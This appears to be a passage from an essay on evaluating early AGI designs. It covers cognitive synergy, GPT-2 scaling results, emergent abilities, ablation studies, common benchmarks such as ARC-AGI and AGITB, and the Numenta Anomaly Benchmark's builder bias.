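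Richard Loosemore said a robot that could make coffee would interest him only if it had first learned a series of skills leading up to that one. Goertzel objected that a developer could program in the final skill and have the system reveal it gradually, as if it were learning. That trick works only if the developer knows the tasks beforehand. Goertzel then suggested a test that might prevent it, in which systems learn a wide variety of unannounced tasks. He predicted that most general designs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, after which their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. He didn't say which parts make up that critical level, so no poor result could have contradicted his prediction.

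An anonymous reader suggested that the difficulty might apply only to designs that rely on synergy. Goertzel agreed that people working within one approach can measure progress, provided they already have some confidence in that approach. He thought it was hard to devise a measure based purely on a system's accomplishments that would also persuade people who knew nothing about its internals. This is a much narrower claim than saying that partial progress can't be measured.

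The roadmap is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 post. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system doing well on tasks from 25% of the areas of human competence would show interesting progress, and that one covering 50% would show very substantial progress. If the strong form of tricky cognitive synergy were true, a mostly complete system might still cover hardly any of those areas.

### GPT-2 as a counterexample

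Language models were once weak at most tasks and now lead on nearly all standard benchmarks, so their early results are a good test of the argument. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, tested four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns). The tests were "zero-shot", meaning the models had no training on the particular task.

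| Test | Smallest model | Largest model | Best earlier or specialized systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, choosing a missing common noun | 87.7% | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 46.0% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| One Billion Word, perplexity (lower is better) | 75.2 | 42.2 | 21.8 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | At most 1.0% | 4.1% | 30–50% |

The largest GPT-2 model set records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets. According to OpenAI, it did better than models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books when tested on that same material. If GPT-2 counts as a partial general system, this contradicts the claim that a simpler, specialized program will win any test. A defender of that claim could reply that these tests favored GPT-2 because they measured text prediction, which it had been trained to do.

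Specialized systems easily outperformed GPT-2 on tasks other than the text prediction it was trained for. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best other system trained without example translations scored 33.5. Its news summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. An evaluator who looked only at rankings on such tasks would have had little reason to take the approach seriously.

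The trend with model size was much more encouraging. On Natural Questions, the largest model gave 5.3 times as many correct answers as the smallest, which did no better than a program that always returns the most common answer to each type of question. On One Billion Word, the one dataset where GPT-2 fell short of the record, its perplexity (roughly, its uncertainty about the next word) fell with every increase in size. On LAMBADA, the two larger models beat the old record, while the two smaller ones fell short of it. Radford and colleagues described the improvement across tasks as log-linear, meaning that multiplying model size by a given factor improved performance by a roughly constant amount. OpenAI expected further gains from more computing power and data.

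Scores improved step by step even on text compression, the kind of measure Goertzel had doubted most. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and researchers score models by the number of bits they need per character of enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia. The four sizes of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, needed 1.16, 1.01, 0.97 and 0.93 bits, against a previous best of 0.99. GPT-2 would not be a practical compressor, because the model itself takes up far more space than the sample.

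These curves are easier to interpret in hindsight. People remember GPT-2 because its successors did so well, and another approach could have leveled off after four rising scores. But the GPT-2 results show that an approach can make visible progress while still ranking badly.

In their 2011 argument, Goertzel and Wigmore applied their hypothesis both to a system with ten components and to systems with no separate parts, in which only some underlying quantity varies continuously. Model size is such a quantity, so the evidence from GPT-2 is strongly against the second version. Defenders of the ten-component version can reasonably reply that it was never about systems like GPT-2, because OpenAI trained each size as a whole and even the 117-million-parameter model is a complete network.

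So the argument holds for designs whose builders make interdependent parts separately, most clearly OpenCog. It is a much weaker excuse for low scores from Monty, because a single Monty learning module is already supposed to learn objects by itself.

### When progress does come in jumps

But language models don't always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. For example, on arithmetic with long answers, the percentage of exactly correct answers rises suddenly, but a score based on the number of wrong digits improves smoothly.

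Partial credit can be misleading too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) similarly objects that, on multiple-choice questions, a model may assign more probability to the correct option without getting any better at telling it apart from the wrong ones.

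Some jumps in ability seem to be real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting values. Certain abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a model learned a particular pattern for connecting words. Earlier work had found that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random start. Goertzel's predicted jump is therefore not absurd, and a flat curve doesn't prove that a design has stopped developing.

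But simpler abilities may be measurable long before the final one appears. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on a task that required it to combine two features. The model reached 70% accuracy on one feature after about 76 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or piece of a word), and on the other after about 338 billion. It needed about 3.6 trillion tokens to produce even 15% of the held-out combinations exactly. For most of that time, an evaluator who scored only the combinations would have missed the clear progress on the separate features. Still, nobody could have been sure at 338 billion tokens that the combinations would follow. Adams and colleagues quote a similar warning that a cognitive architecture that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the rest.

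### Measuring what each part adds

If a design works because of synergy, its builders can test for that synergy directly. One of the roadmap's example tasks does this for language by having an agent learn to build a structure out of blocks through imitation and reward, with or without spoken instructions. The agent should learn faster with the instructions. It doesn't matter whether a narrow program could build the structure faster.

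To find out whether two parts help each other, an evaluator needs four scores: with neither part, with only A, with only B, and with both. The synergy between them is

score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither.

If the parts only add their separate contributions, their synergy is zero. In the ten-part illustration with exponent 6, adding two parts to a system that already has eight gives a synergy of about 0.20. Adding them to a system that has only four gives about 0.02. A test with a few thousand questions could detect even the smaller value, so the builders could check for synergy when the system was only 60% complete and still far behind the narrow program.

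In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) made this kind of comparison on agents built from language models, testing all 32 combinations of five additions to a model's instructions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, a small Llama model with tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten runs, compared with 0.177 for all five additions.

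Liu's results also show a hint of synergy between structured reasoning and reflection. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the average score to 0.215, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.193. If those losses added up, the score with both would have been 0.175, but it was 0.220. The two additions seem to have offset each other's harm, though together they did not improve on tool use alone. A builder who tried them one at a time would have rejected both and missed the interaction.

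*Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) reports that memory alone lowered an agent's average score on tasks with text and images by 0.4 points, while memory that guided a planner raised it by 3.5 points. This gain is evidence of synergy only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from the planner alone.

The parts of these agents also seem to depend on each other much less than a sixth-power rule implies. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a training method with five components, and leaving out any one of them lowered the agent's score by 3% to 28%. Under a sixth-power rule, losing one of five equal parts would lower the score by 74%. All these agents start from an already capable language model, so we can't tell from their results how strongly OpenCog's parts depend on each other. The results do show that builders have to measure synergy rather than assume it.

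A single figure for each part is not enough. Liu also calculated Shapley values, which average what a component adds over all the combinations it could join. In the ten-part illustration, every part has a Shapley value of 0.1 whether the exponent is 1 or 6, so the average does not show the dependence between parts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a component's measured contribution holds only for the configuration in which it was tested. Builders therefore need to repeat the measurement as the system grows.

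An unfinished system still needs testing, because the builders of a worthless design could also blame missing parts. Builders who appeal to synergy should say in advance which parts the system needs and which of them should help each other. If all those parts are in place and performance hasn't jumped as predicted, they can't save the hypothesis by adding another part to the list.

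## Choosing between a common test and one made for a single system

Builders who have committed to a prediction still have to choose a test for it. They can use a test based on their own system's theory or a common test based on a theory of intelligence in general.

A common test takes its tasks from a theory of intelligence in general, which lists what any intelligent system should be able to do, however it works inside. If remembering new facts is on the list, Soar, Monty and a language model all get the same memory tasks. A test made for a single system takes its tasks from the theory of how that system works. Monty stores an object as features at locations, so it should recognize a cup when its sensor starts from an unfamiliar spot, and it should fail to recognize the cup if someone keeps the features but scrambles their locations. The scrambled cup is a good check on Monty's theory,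 but the designer of a common test would have no reason to include it.

If a system fails a common test, its builders can dispute the definition of intelligence behind the test. They can't make that objection when the system fails tasks derived from their own theory. But passing those tasks doesn't show whether a rival design would have done better. A common test can show this.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

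*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its thinking. The paper takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth a tenth of the total score.

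| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

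An evaluator works by hand through descriptions of narrower abilities, rather than a fixed set of questions, and may add the best tests available at the time. General knowledge, for instance, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth two points. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Because there is no answer key, developers can't train a system on one, but two evaluators could reasonably reach different totals.

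The zeros for memory storage matter most to builders of early general designs. This part tests whether a system retains new information from recent experience, such as by learning a procedure and carrying it out later when given its name. Soar and NARS are supposed to retain what they learn. If one of them earned full marks here and nothing elsewhere, it would beat GPT-5 at a basic ability but still total only 10%, far below GPT-4. Evaluators of such designs should therefore publish all ten scores. Monty would have more trouble, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out touch and movement.

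The total also depends on a decision to let strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages that penalize uneven scores. A system that scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean (the square root of 80 × 20) of 40, and a harmonic mean, which is stricter still, of 32. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 on all three.

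Fourati's final measure averages over the range of means from the harmonic to the ordinary. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, which is one point above the total in the table, to 24%. In a simulation, raising only GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% substantially increased its result.

As support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. The stricter averages also don't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. For an early design with eight abilities missing, the stricter averages would stay near zero however much the other two improved. The ordinary average would still rise, but it would not show any dependence between the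 parts.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

The framework that Burnell, Kelly and their colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also draws ten parts from the study of human thinking, but the parts differ. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. General knowledge, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, is treated as one kind of memory. Speed is not one of the ten, and control of a body counts as part of generation. A robot with good motor control and little knowledge would therefore look considerably better under this framework than under the Hendrycks score.

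An evaluation has three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks, each targeting one of ten faculties. The tasks are kept secret and vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results. Second, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of the system.

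The framework is still mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and Kelly think existing benchmarks are insufficient for profiling real ones. To fill the gaps, they announced a public contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. Between March 17 and April 16, entrants could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant, the contest's premise was that general benchmarks do not separate recall from reasoning.

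An early design could take these tests whatever its mechanism, because the framework covers only what a system accomplishes. Its builders would probably learn little from the profile, though. If every adult in the sample gets more than 20% of the memory tasks right, neither a system that gets 2% right nor one that gets 20% right outperforms anyone. The evaluator should keep the raw scores, which would show the tenfold difference.

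Burnell and Kelly also want to test each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They concede that this can make the results harder to interpret, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet is demonstrating search ability rather than memory. A language model attached to an early design as a translator would cause the same problem.

### ARC-AGI and the effect of the set-up

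The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. According to the foundation's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured passive reasoning on visual puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to adapt to an environment it can act on.

In ARC-AGI-3, the system enters a simple two-dimensional game without instructions. It takes an action, sees what changes, and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning before it can plan. The games assume only basic notions, such as objects, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of them. The number of actions also matters, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

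The latest scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize in September, and those for the others come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

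This matters for early designs because many of them have a lasting memory as part of the architecture. Making Soar start each move with nothing but written notes would disable part of what the test is supposed to measure. If Soar keeps its memory, its result should be compared with the adapter column, where the leading scores are close to 100%, rather than with 49.8%.

Small systems can also score well on a common test such as ARC-AGI. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 with what ARC Prize describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Neither system is an early general design in the sense used here, but their results weaken the argument that a common test is only for the largest models.

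AERA's aim of learning unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings is close to what ARC-AGI-3 requires. NARS fits the test less well. Wang objected that the original ARC was entirely visual and did not encourage perception at several levels, from parts to wholes. He thought even Bongard problems, in which the solver finds the rule that separates two groups of drawings, were more suitable. ARC-AGI-3 suits NARS better than the original did because it lets a system learn from the effects of its actions, but somebody would still have to turn the pictures into Narsese. If that person labels one shape "key" and another "door", they have already solved much of the puzzle.

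The benchmark may not stay informative for long. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's yearly contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports plans for a fourth version in early 2027.

### AGITB and the prediction of signals

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) bases the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) on the premise that high-level intelligence can grow out of predicting low-level signals. It proposes twelve requirements for any general intelligence, with one test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit inputs and, after each one, has to predict the next. The bits have no meaning, so human knowledge and language play almost no part in the tests.

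One test checks whether the system can adapt to a change of rhythm. A fresh copy of the system gets a stream of inputs that are silent except at every seventh step, when a single bit comes on. Once it can reproduce this pattern, the interval changes to eight steps, and it has to learn the new pattern. The silent inputs all look alike, so the system can predict the signal only by keeping track of how many have gone by.

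Another test measures generalization. The system learns several sequences in which a pattern of bits appears, moves one place to the right at each step and then vanishes. The evaluator then presents a pattern that was in none of them, 0001001000. The system must predict 0000100100, the same pattern moved one place to the right, and a copy that has not seen the sequences must fail to predict it. Memorizing the sequences is not enough to pass. Learning which single bit tends to follow which is not enough either, because the patterns keep vanishing and most bits are sometimes followed by silence.

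A third test checks whether every input leaves a permanent trace. Two copies of the system receive histories that differ by one input near the start and then match for a long time. To pass, the copies must make different predictions at some point during a long series of new inputs. Šprogar admits that no system with a fixed amount of memory can meet the underlying requirement exactly, so the test covers only a limited period. Burnell and Kelly, by contrast, list forgetting outdated information as a useful ability. NARS has to work with limited resources, so its builders could reasonably reject a permanent trace as a condition of intelligence.

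The scoring is strict. A system must pass all twelve tests, and most of them run 5,000 times with random inputs and allow no failures. A system with a 99.9% chance of passing each independent run would pass all 5,000 less than 1% of the time. Requiring perfection makes a lucky pass unlikely, but the builders of an unfinished design would learn more from the success rate on each test.

Šprogar reports results for two systems. The first was a small neural network that learned continuously from its prediction errors. After a long random history, it could lose the ability to learn even sequences of two inputs unless its learning rate and weights were limited. It also did not pass the generalization test. The second was a learner that Šprogar assembled to break the testbed. It combined a similar network with statistics on which bits follow which, a rule for switching between the two, and a built-in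 preference for explaining any change as a shift of the whole pattern. After Šprogar tuned it against its own failures, it passed all twelve tests, although he does not regard it as intelligent in any meaningful sense.

For this reason Šprogar counts a pass only if the developers did not know the tests, and no such pass has been reported. He gives no results for language models or for any of the five designs introduced earlier. He expects language models to conflict with the requirement to start without knowledge. The test for that requirement would not detect this conflict, though, because it only checks that fresh copies behave alike.

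Šprogar says that an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute them, but it would only show that they are not sufficient for intelligence, which he already grants. To show that a requirement is unnecessary, someone would have to find a generally intelligent system that doesn't meet it. People are the obvious candidates, but nobody can restart a brain from the same state to see whether it makes the same predictions.

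AGITB is therefore better for finding faults than for judging whole designs. A team working on NARS or AERA could encode each bit as an event and learn something specific from a failure on the rhythm test. AGITB suits Monty less well, because Monty's learning modules take a location with each feature and a stream of bits contains no locations.

### The AGI Preschool

In 2009, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed the AGI Preschool, which was designed for young systems and based on theory from child development. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) describes it as a limited world in which a system learns through interactive lessons while evaluators observe its progress. The system has to learn tasks from how the world works or from interacting with others, and then generalize them.

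The preschool would suit OpenCog, whose builders want many kinds of learning to work together, and it would measure adaptivity directly. But somebody has to build the world and teach in it, and two teachers may give unequal amounts of help. A developer who knows the lessons could also program in the final skills and release them gradually. Goertzel himself described this trick two years later.

### The case against a common measure

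Wang holds that researchers cannot meaningfully compare the intelligence of systems built on very different ideas of what intelligence is. A model of the brain should resemble the brain, while a system built on a principle of rationality should follow that principle. Most schools of AI research still use problem-solving tests, but they choose the problems for different reasons and interpret the scores differently. Wang therefore considers shared milestones and benchmark problems as meaningless as a shared measure. Jordi Bieger and colleagues, who study how to evaluate general-purpose AI, have likewise called a single standard battery of tests futile.

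Wang does allow evaluators to compare systems whose builders have similar ideas of intelligence, and to compare NARS with people or animals, since all three have to adapt with limited knowledge and resources. He expects that some pairs of systems can't be ranked, since each will do better in its own environment. An "IQ" for machines could at most be a rank among the systems compared so far, and it would change as evaluators added new ones.

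Wang's thesis is convincing about the label "more intelligent" but not about milestones and benchmarks. Two teams can disagree about what intelligence is and still agree on which of their systems learned a new game from fewer moves. Wang himself puts ordinary programs, machine learning and NARS on one graph of ability over time. If that graph makes sense, so does comparing their rates of learning on shared tasks. His thesis would also let any builder avoid comparison with other systems by adopting a sufficiently unusual definition of intelligence.

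John Hawkins, a data scientist (not Jeff Hawkins of the Monty project), argues that researchers have mostly turned their intuitions about intelligence into artificial tasks, and that those tasks have a poor record. Games and conversation once seemed to require human-like intelligence, until programs managed them without it. Hawkins expected programs to solve ARC's abstract puzzles without it too, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is consistent with that prediction.

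He would rather see evidence that a system can do real work reliably, and he borrows three methods from data science. One is to test a system on work that came after its training data. For example, a system trained only on documents from before the Bitcoin white paper would be given that paper's references and asked to produce research of similar value. Another is to leave a whole group of material out of training, then have the system write a textbook in a language in which it has never seen the subject, for example. The last is to simulate an office job whose rules occasionally conflict, so the system must recognize when to ask for more information or pass a case to a manager. For each task, he varies how specific the instructions are, from naming the exact problem to giving only the general area.

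These methods would make things worse for most early designs, because NARS and Monty cannot write a textbook. Hawkins aims his proposals mainly at systems like today's language models, and he expects simulated worlds to be essential for understanding which architectures lead to general intelligence. The record he describes mainly shows that people read too much into passing a test. It is no reason to ignore a failure on a task the design should already be able to do.

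### The case for a common yardstick

Anyone who builds a general system claims that it will eventually handle tasks its builders did not choose, and a common test is the most direct way to check that claim. If each team tests only what its own theory predicts, every team can report steady success for decades, and outsiders cannot tell which designs are making progress. Researchers deciding which project to join and funders deciding which to support still have to compare designs, and without a good measure they will rely on reputation and demonstrations.

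Common tests can also reveal weaknesses that the leading developers would not have looked for. Language models did very well on the benchmarks their makers usually quoted, but two of them scored zero for storing new memories when tested on a list of abilities taken from psychology. That result helps the builders of other designs. If Soar or NARS did well on the same memory tasks, even people who reject their theories would have to take the result seriously, whereas success on a test made for a single system would hardly persuade them.

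Burnell and Kelly add that without an agreed way to measure progress, people overestimate some systems and underestimate others, and policymakers have little evidence to guide their decisions. A shared measure doesn't require a shared theory of how minds work, because evaluators can compare what systems accomplish without agreeing on how they do it. A shared test can also stay the same when a theory changes, so a team that fails its own test and rewrites it to fit a revised theory still can't change the tasks other systems have taken.

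The case for common tests is strong enough that the builders of an early general design should not avoid them altogether. But it supports comparing systems on particular abilities, not by a single total score. The Hendrycks and DeepMind lists divide the mind differently, and Fourati's calculation shows how much a total can change when only the averaging method changes. The case also holds only for common tests that can detect the design's abilities.

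### Which question calls for which test

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to decide.

| Question | Test to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: which system is better at this now? | Common test | Scores for each ability, with set-up and prior content |
| Diagnosis: which part of the design is at fault? | Theory-specific test | Which prediction failed, and under what conditions |
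| Funding: is this design worth more time and money? | Both | Predictions met, and progress on a shared ability |
| Trust: can people rely on it for this job? | Trial on the job itself | Error rates, and whether it asks for help when unsure |

A common test can help with diagnosis by showing where to look. A team that sees a low memory score, for example, might write a theory-specific test of how its system stores events. Neither kind of test is enough to justify trusting a system. Burnell and Kelly warn that tests of cognitive abilities cannot replace an evaluation of the work a system will do. Hawkins's simulated office is a reasonable model for such an evaluation.

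Builders should run both kinds of test when they claim to be better than another approach, when they ask for substantial new funding, or when their system has passed its own tests several times in a row. The common test can be small. A team whose theory is about learning could choose one set of shared learning tasks, run it at the beginning and end of a funding period, and include a narrow baseline each time. The team should fix the tasks and set-up at the start so it cannot later pick whichever comparison looks best.

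The two kinds of test may give conflicting results. If a system does well on the common test but fails the tests based on its own theory, its success probably comes from something other than the mechanism the builders describe, such as prior content or an attached language model. If it passes its own tests but fails the common one, the evaluator should first check whether the common test could have detected any progress. If it could, and the score stays flat from one funding period to the next while the system keeps passing its own tests, the builders' theory may be accurate even though the system is not becoming more general.

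## Stating what the system should do before looking at what it can do

People who have worked on a system for years know what it does well, and those tasks come to mind first when they design a test. Such a test records what the system *can* do, whereas the system's theory implies what it *should* do if its mechanisms work as the builders believe.

Suppose the builders of a robot have often watched it sort blocks by color, and they put color sorting in the test. The robot will pass whether or not their theory is right, so passing is no evidence for the theory. If the theory also implies that the robot can learn to sort by weight, which nobody has tried, the robot could pass or fail that task. A test needs tasks like this, and the builders have to write them down before trying them.

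Before Monty, Numenta, a company co-founded by Jeff Hawkins of the Monty project, developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a learning method modeled on the neocortex. In a thread on the company's forum, *Has anyone tested Numenta on well-known benchmarks?*, a user asked whether anyone had tried HTM on tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Another user replied that HTM does different things from other networks, and asked how deep learning models would do on "HTM problem sets". That question is fair if the problems come from HTM's theory, but if they are problems that people have already seen HTM solve, the comparison favors HTM from the start.

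### A benchmark made by one of the contestants

Numenta also built its own benchmark, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which tests how well a program spots unusual events in a stream of measurements. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced it in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. They worked at Numenta and had helped develop the HTM detector that they ranked on the benchmark.

The data consist of 58 series, such as the load on a server or the temperature of a machine, with a total of 365,551 measurements. A detector reads each series in order and cannot look ahead. It can learn from the first 15% of the series before scoring starts. People marked the anomalies by hand under written rules, and each anomaly has a window of time around it. A detector earns points for its first alarm inside a window, and an earlier alarm earns more. It loses points for alarms outside the windows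 and for windows it misses.

The published score puts these points on a common scale:

score = 100 × (detector's points − points for no alarms) / (points for perfect detection − points for no alarms).

A detector that never raises an alarm therefore gets 0, and a perfect one gets 100.

| Detector | Score in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Numenta HTM | 64.7 |
| Twitter ADVec | 47.1 |
| Etsy Skyline | 35.7 |
| Random alarms | 16.8 |

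Random alarms score above zero because the software picks the alarm threshold that gives each detector its best score on the whole data set. This gave HTM no special advantage, but all these scores come from thresholds tuned on the test data.

Lavin and Ahmad started by describing the ideal detector. It catches every anomaly as early as possible, raises no false alarms, and works without looking ahead or needing anyone to adjust it for each data set. Stating requirements in advance is good practice, but these closely match Lavin and Ahmad's description of HTM as a method that learns continuously and copes with many kinds of data without manual tuning.

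*Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), a later Numenta paper, explains that each detector must use the same settings for every series because automated systems have to work that way in practice. The rule was awkward for ADVec, which requires a person to specify the length of the data's repeating cycle. Lavin and Ahmad set it to 150 measurements. Another Twitter program determines the cycle length automatically, but it could not do so for some of the series, and Lavin and Ahmad left the program out of the table.

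An outsider cannot easily tell whether such rules came from the job or from HTM's strengths, because they fit both. But the developers have a good case. A company that monitors thousands of sensors cannot tune a detector for each one. Lavin and Ahmad adjusted ADVec's settings to raise its score, published all the code and data, and invited others to add detectors. Numenta also posted results that did not favor HTM. According to the forum thread *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark*, another method, ARTime, took first place on the official scoreboard in 2022.

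### Problems with the data

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined NAB and other popular collections, including those from Yahoo and NASA. They reported problems that are too easy, anomalies packed too closely together, wrong labels, and anomalies that cluster near the end of a series. Some faults are more common in some collections than in others. For example, they showed the clustering for Yahoo and NASA but not for NAB.

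They called a problem trivial if one line of code, using only basic operations such as averages and differences, could solve it. By this standard, 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%) were trivial. They gave no count for NAB, but wrote that most of its examples can also be solved with one line.

Wu and Keogh's best evidence against NAB comes from a record of New York taxi demand from July 2014 to January 2015. The labels mark five anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. They found at least seven more events that stood out just as clearly, including Independence Day, Labor Day and a street protest. They also traced the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day. A detector that noticed the protest would have lost points for a false alarm, so a very good detector could get a low score on this series.

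Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon all these collections, although they praised the makers' effort and called NAB commendably diverse. A thread on Numenta's forum took its title, *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, from their paper. One user objected that a fair challenge would require the same line of code to work on all 58 series. The objection is reasonable because Wu and Keogh chose the numbers in their code separately for each Yahoo series. Another user dismissed much of the paper at first, but decided this was too harsh after looking at the taxi data and corresponding with one of the paper's authors.

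Outside designers are one remedy for builders' bias, but they can be hard to find. Wu and Keogh wrote to hundreds of research groups asking for data for a replacement collection, so that it would not reflect only their own interests, but nobody sent any. They also assumed that each test series should contain exactly one anomaly. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, lists the assumption that anomalies appear only once as one of the unrealistic features of common data sets.

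### Finding out which part earned the score

Even with perfect labels, a high NAB score would not show that HTM's theory is right, because some parts of the detector have nothing to do with the neocortex. To find out what the theory contributes, an evaluator needs a narrow baseline, a simple special-purpose program run on the same test. If the baseline passes, the test does not require the ability it is meant to show.

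The random detector in the 2015 table shows only what a program can score by chance. A later community edition of the benchmark, htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, adds a more demanding baseline. Numenta's detector contains a simple threshold rule, and the community edition lists that rule's score when it runs alone. The rule scores 50.83, more than ADVec or Skyline, while the full HTM detector scores about 70. This partly meets the forum user's challenge, since one simple rule does fairly well across the whole benchmark, but something else in the detector must explain the remaining gap of almost 20 points.

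Much of the rest depends on a statistical step that compares each prediction error with recent errors, so that a noisy series does not set off constant alarms. Without this step, the HTM detector's score falls to 53.62. In another forum thread, *Htm.core vs NuPIC on NAB*, a user of a different version of HTM reported that the score rose from around 50 to about 65 after they added a check for values outside the usual range. Another user tried the same change and saw little difference.

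The most direct test of the theory came from fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), a blog post by the developer of Comportex, an independent HTM program. HTM is supposed to remember long sequences, so it might predict C after the letters A, B but D after X, B. A simpler, "first-order" memory uses only the B and has to make the same prediction both times. With first-order memory and several other changes, Comportex scored 64.6, compared with 65.3 for Numenta's version at the time.

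In further trials, fxai changed one thing at a time. Restoring the standard longer memory lowered the score by 2.6 points, and hiding the time of day from the program lowered it by 3.8. These figures come from fxai's own version of the scoring rules, and fxai admitted that Comportex might have subtle faults. Still, the result is awkward for HTM's theory, especially since some of the artificial series in NAB were designed to contain longer patterns.

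NAB is therefore reasonable evidence that the HTM detector finds anomalies, but it gives little evidence about whether long sequence memory is the reason. A test derived from the theory would use series in which each value and each step from one value to the next is normal, and only the longer order is wrong. The builders would predict that removing the longer memory sharply lowers the score on those series.

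Removing a part is a strong test only if the builders first predict which abilities will suffer and which will not. Almost any program gets worse when it loses a part, so a general decline proves little. Evaluators should replace the part with a simple substitute and then retune the other settings, because the builders chose the old ones for the complete system.

### Builders as graders

Numenta chose the tasks in NAB, but a program calculated the scores. Scores depend more on judgment when builders grade their own theory. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed the Newell Test, a list of broad criteria for theories of human cognition, and used it to grade ACT-R, their own cognitive architecture.

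The criteria go back to Allen Newell, whose call for a unified theory of cognition also inspired Soar. Anderson and Lebiere therefore have a good defense against the charge that they made up a list to suit ACT-R. But deciding how well a theory meets a broad criterion takes judgment, and people know their own system's successes better than those of other systems. Anderson and Lebiere would have been safer writing down the evidence for each grade and having their critics assign the grades.

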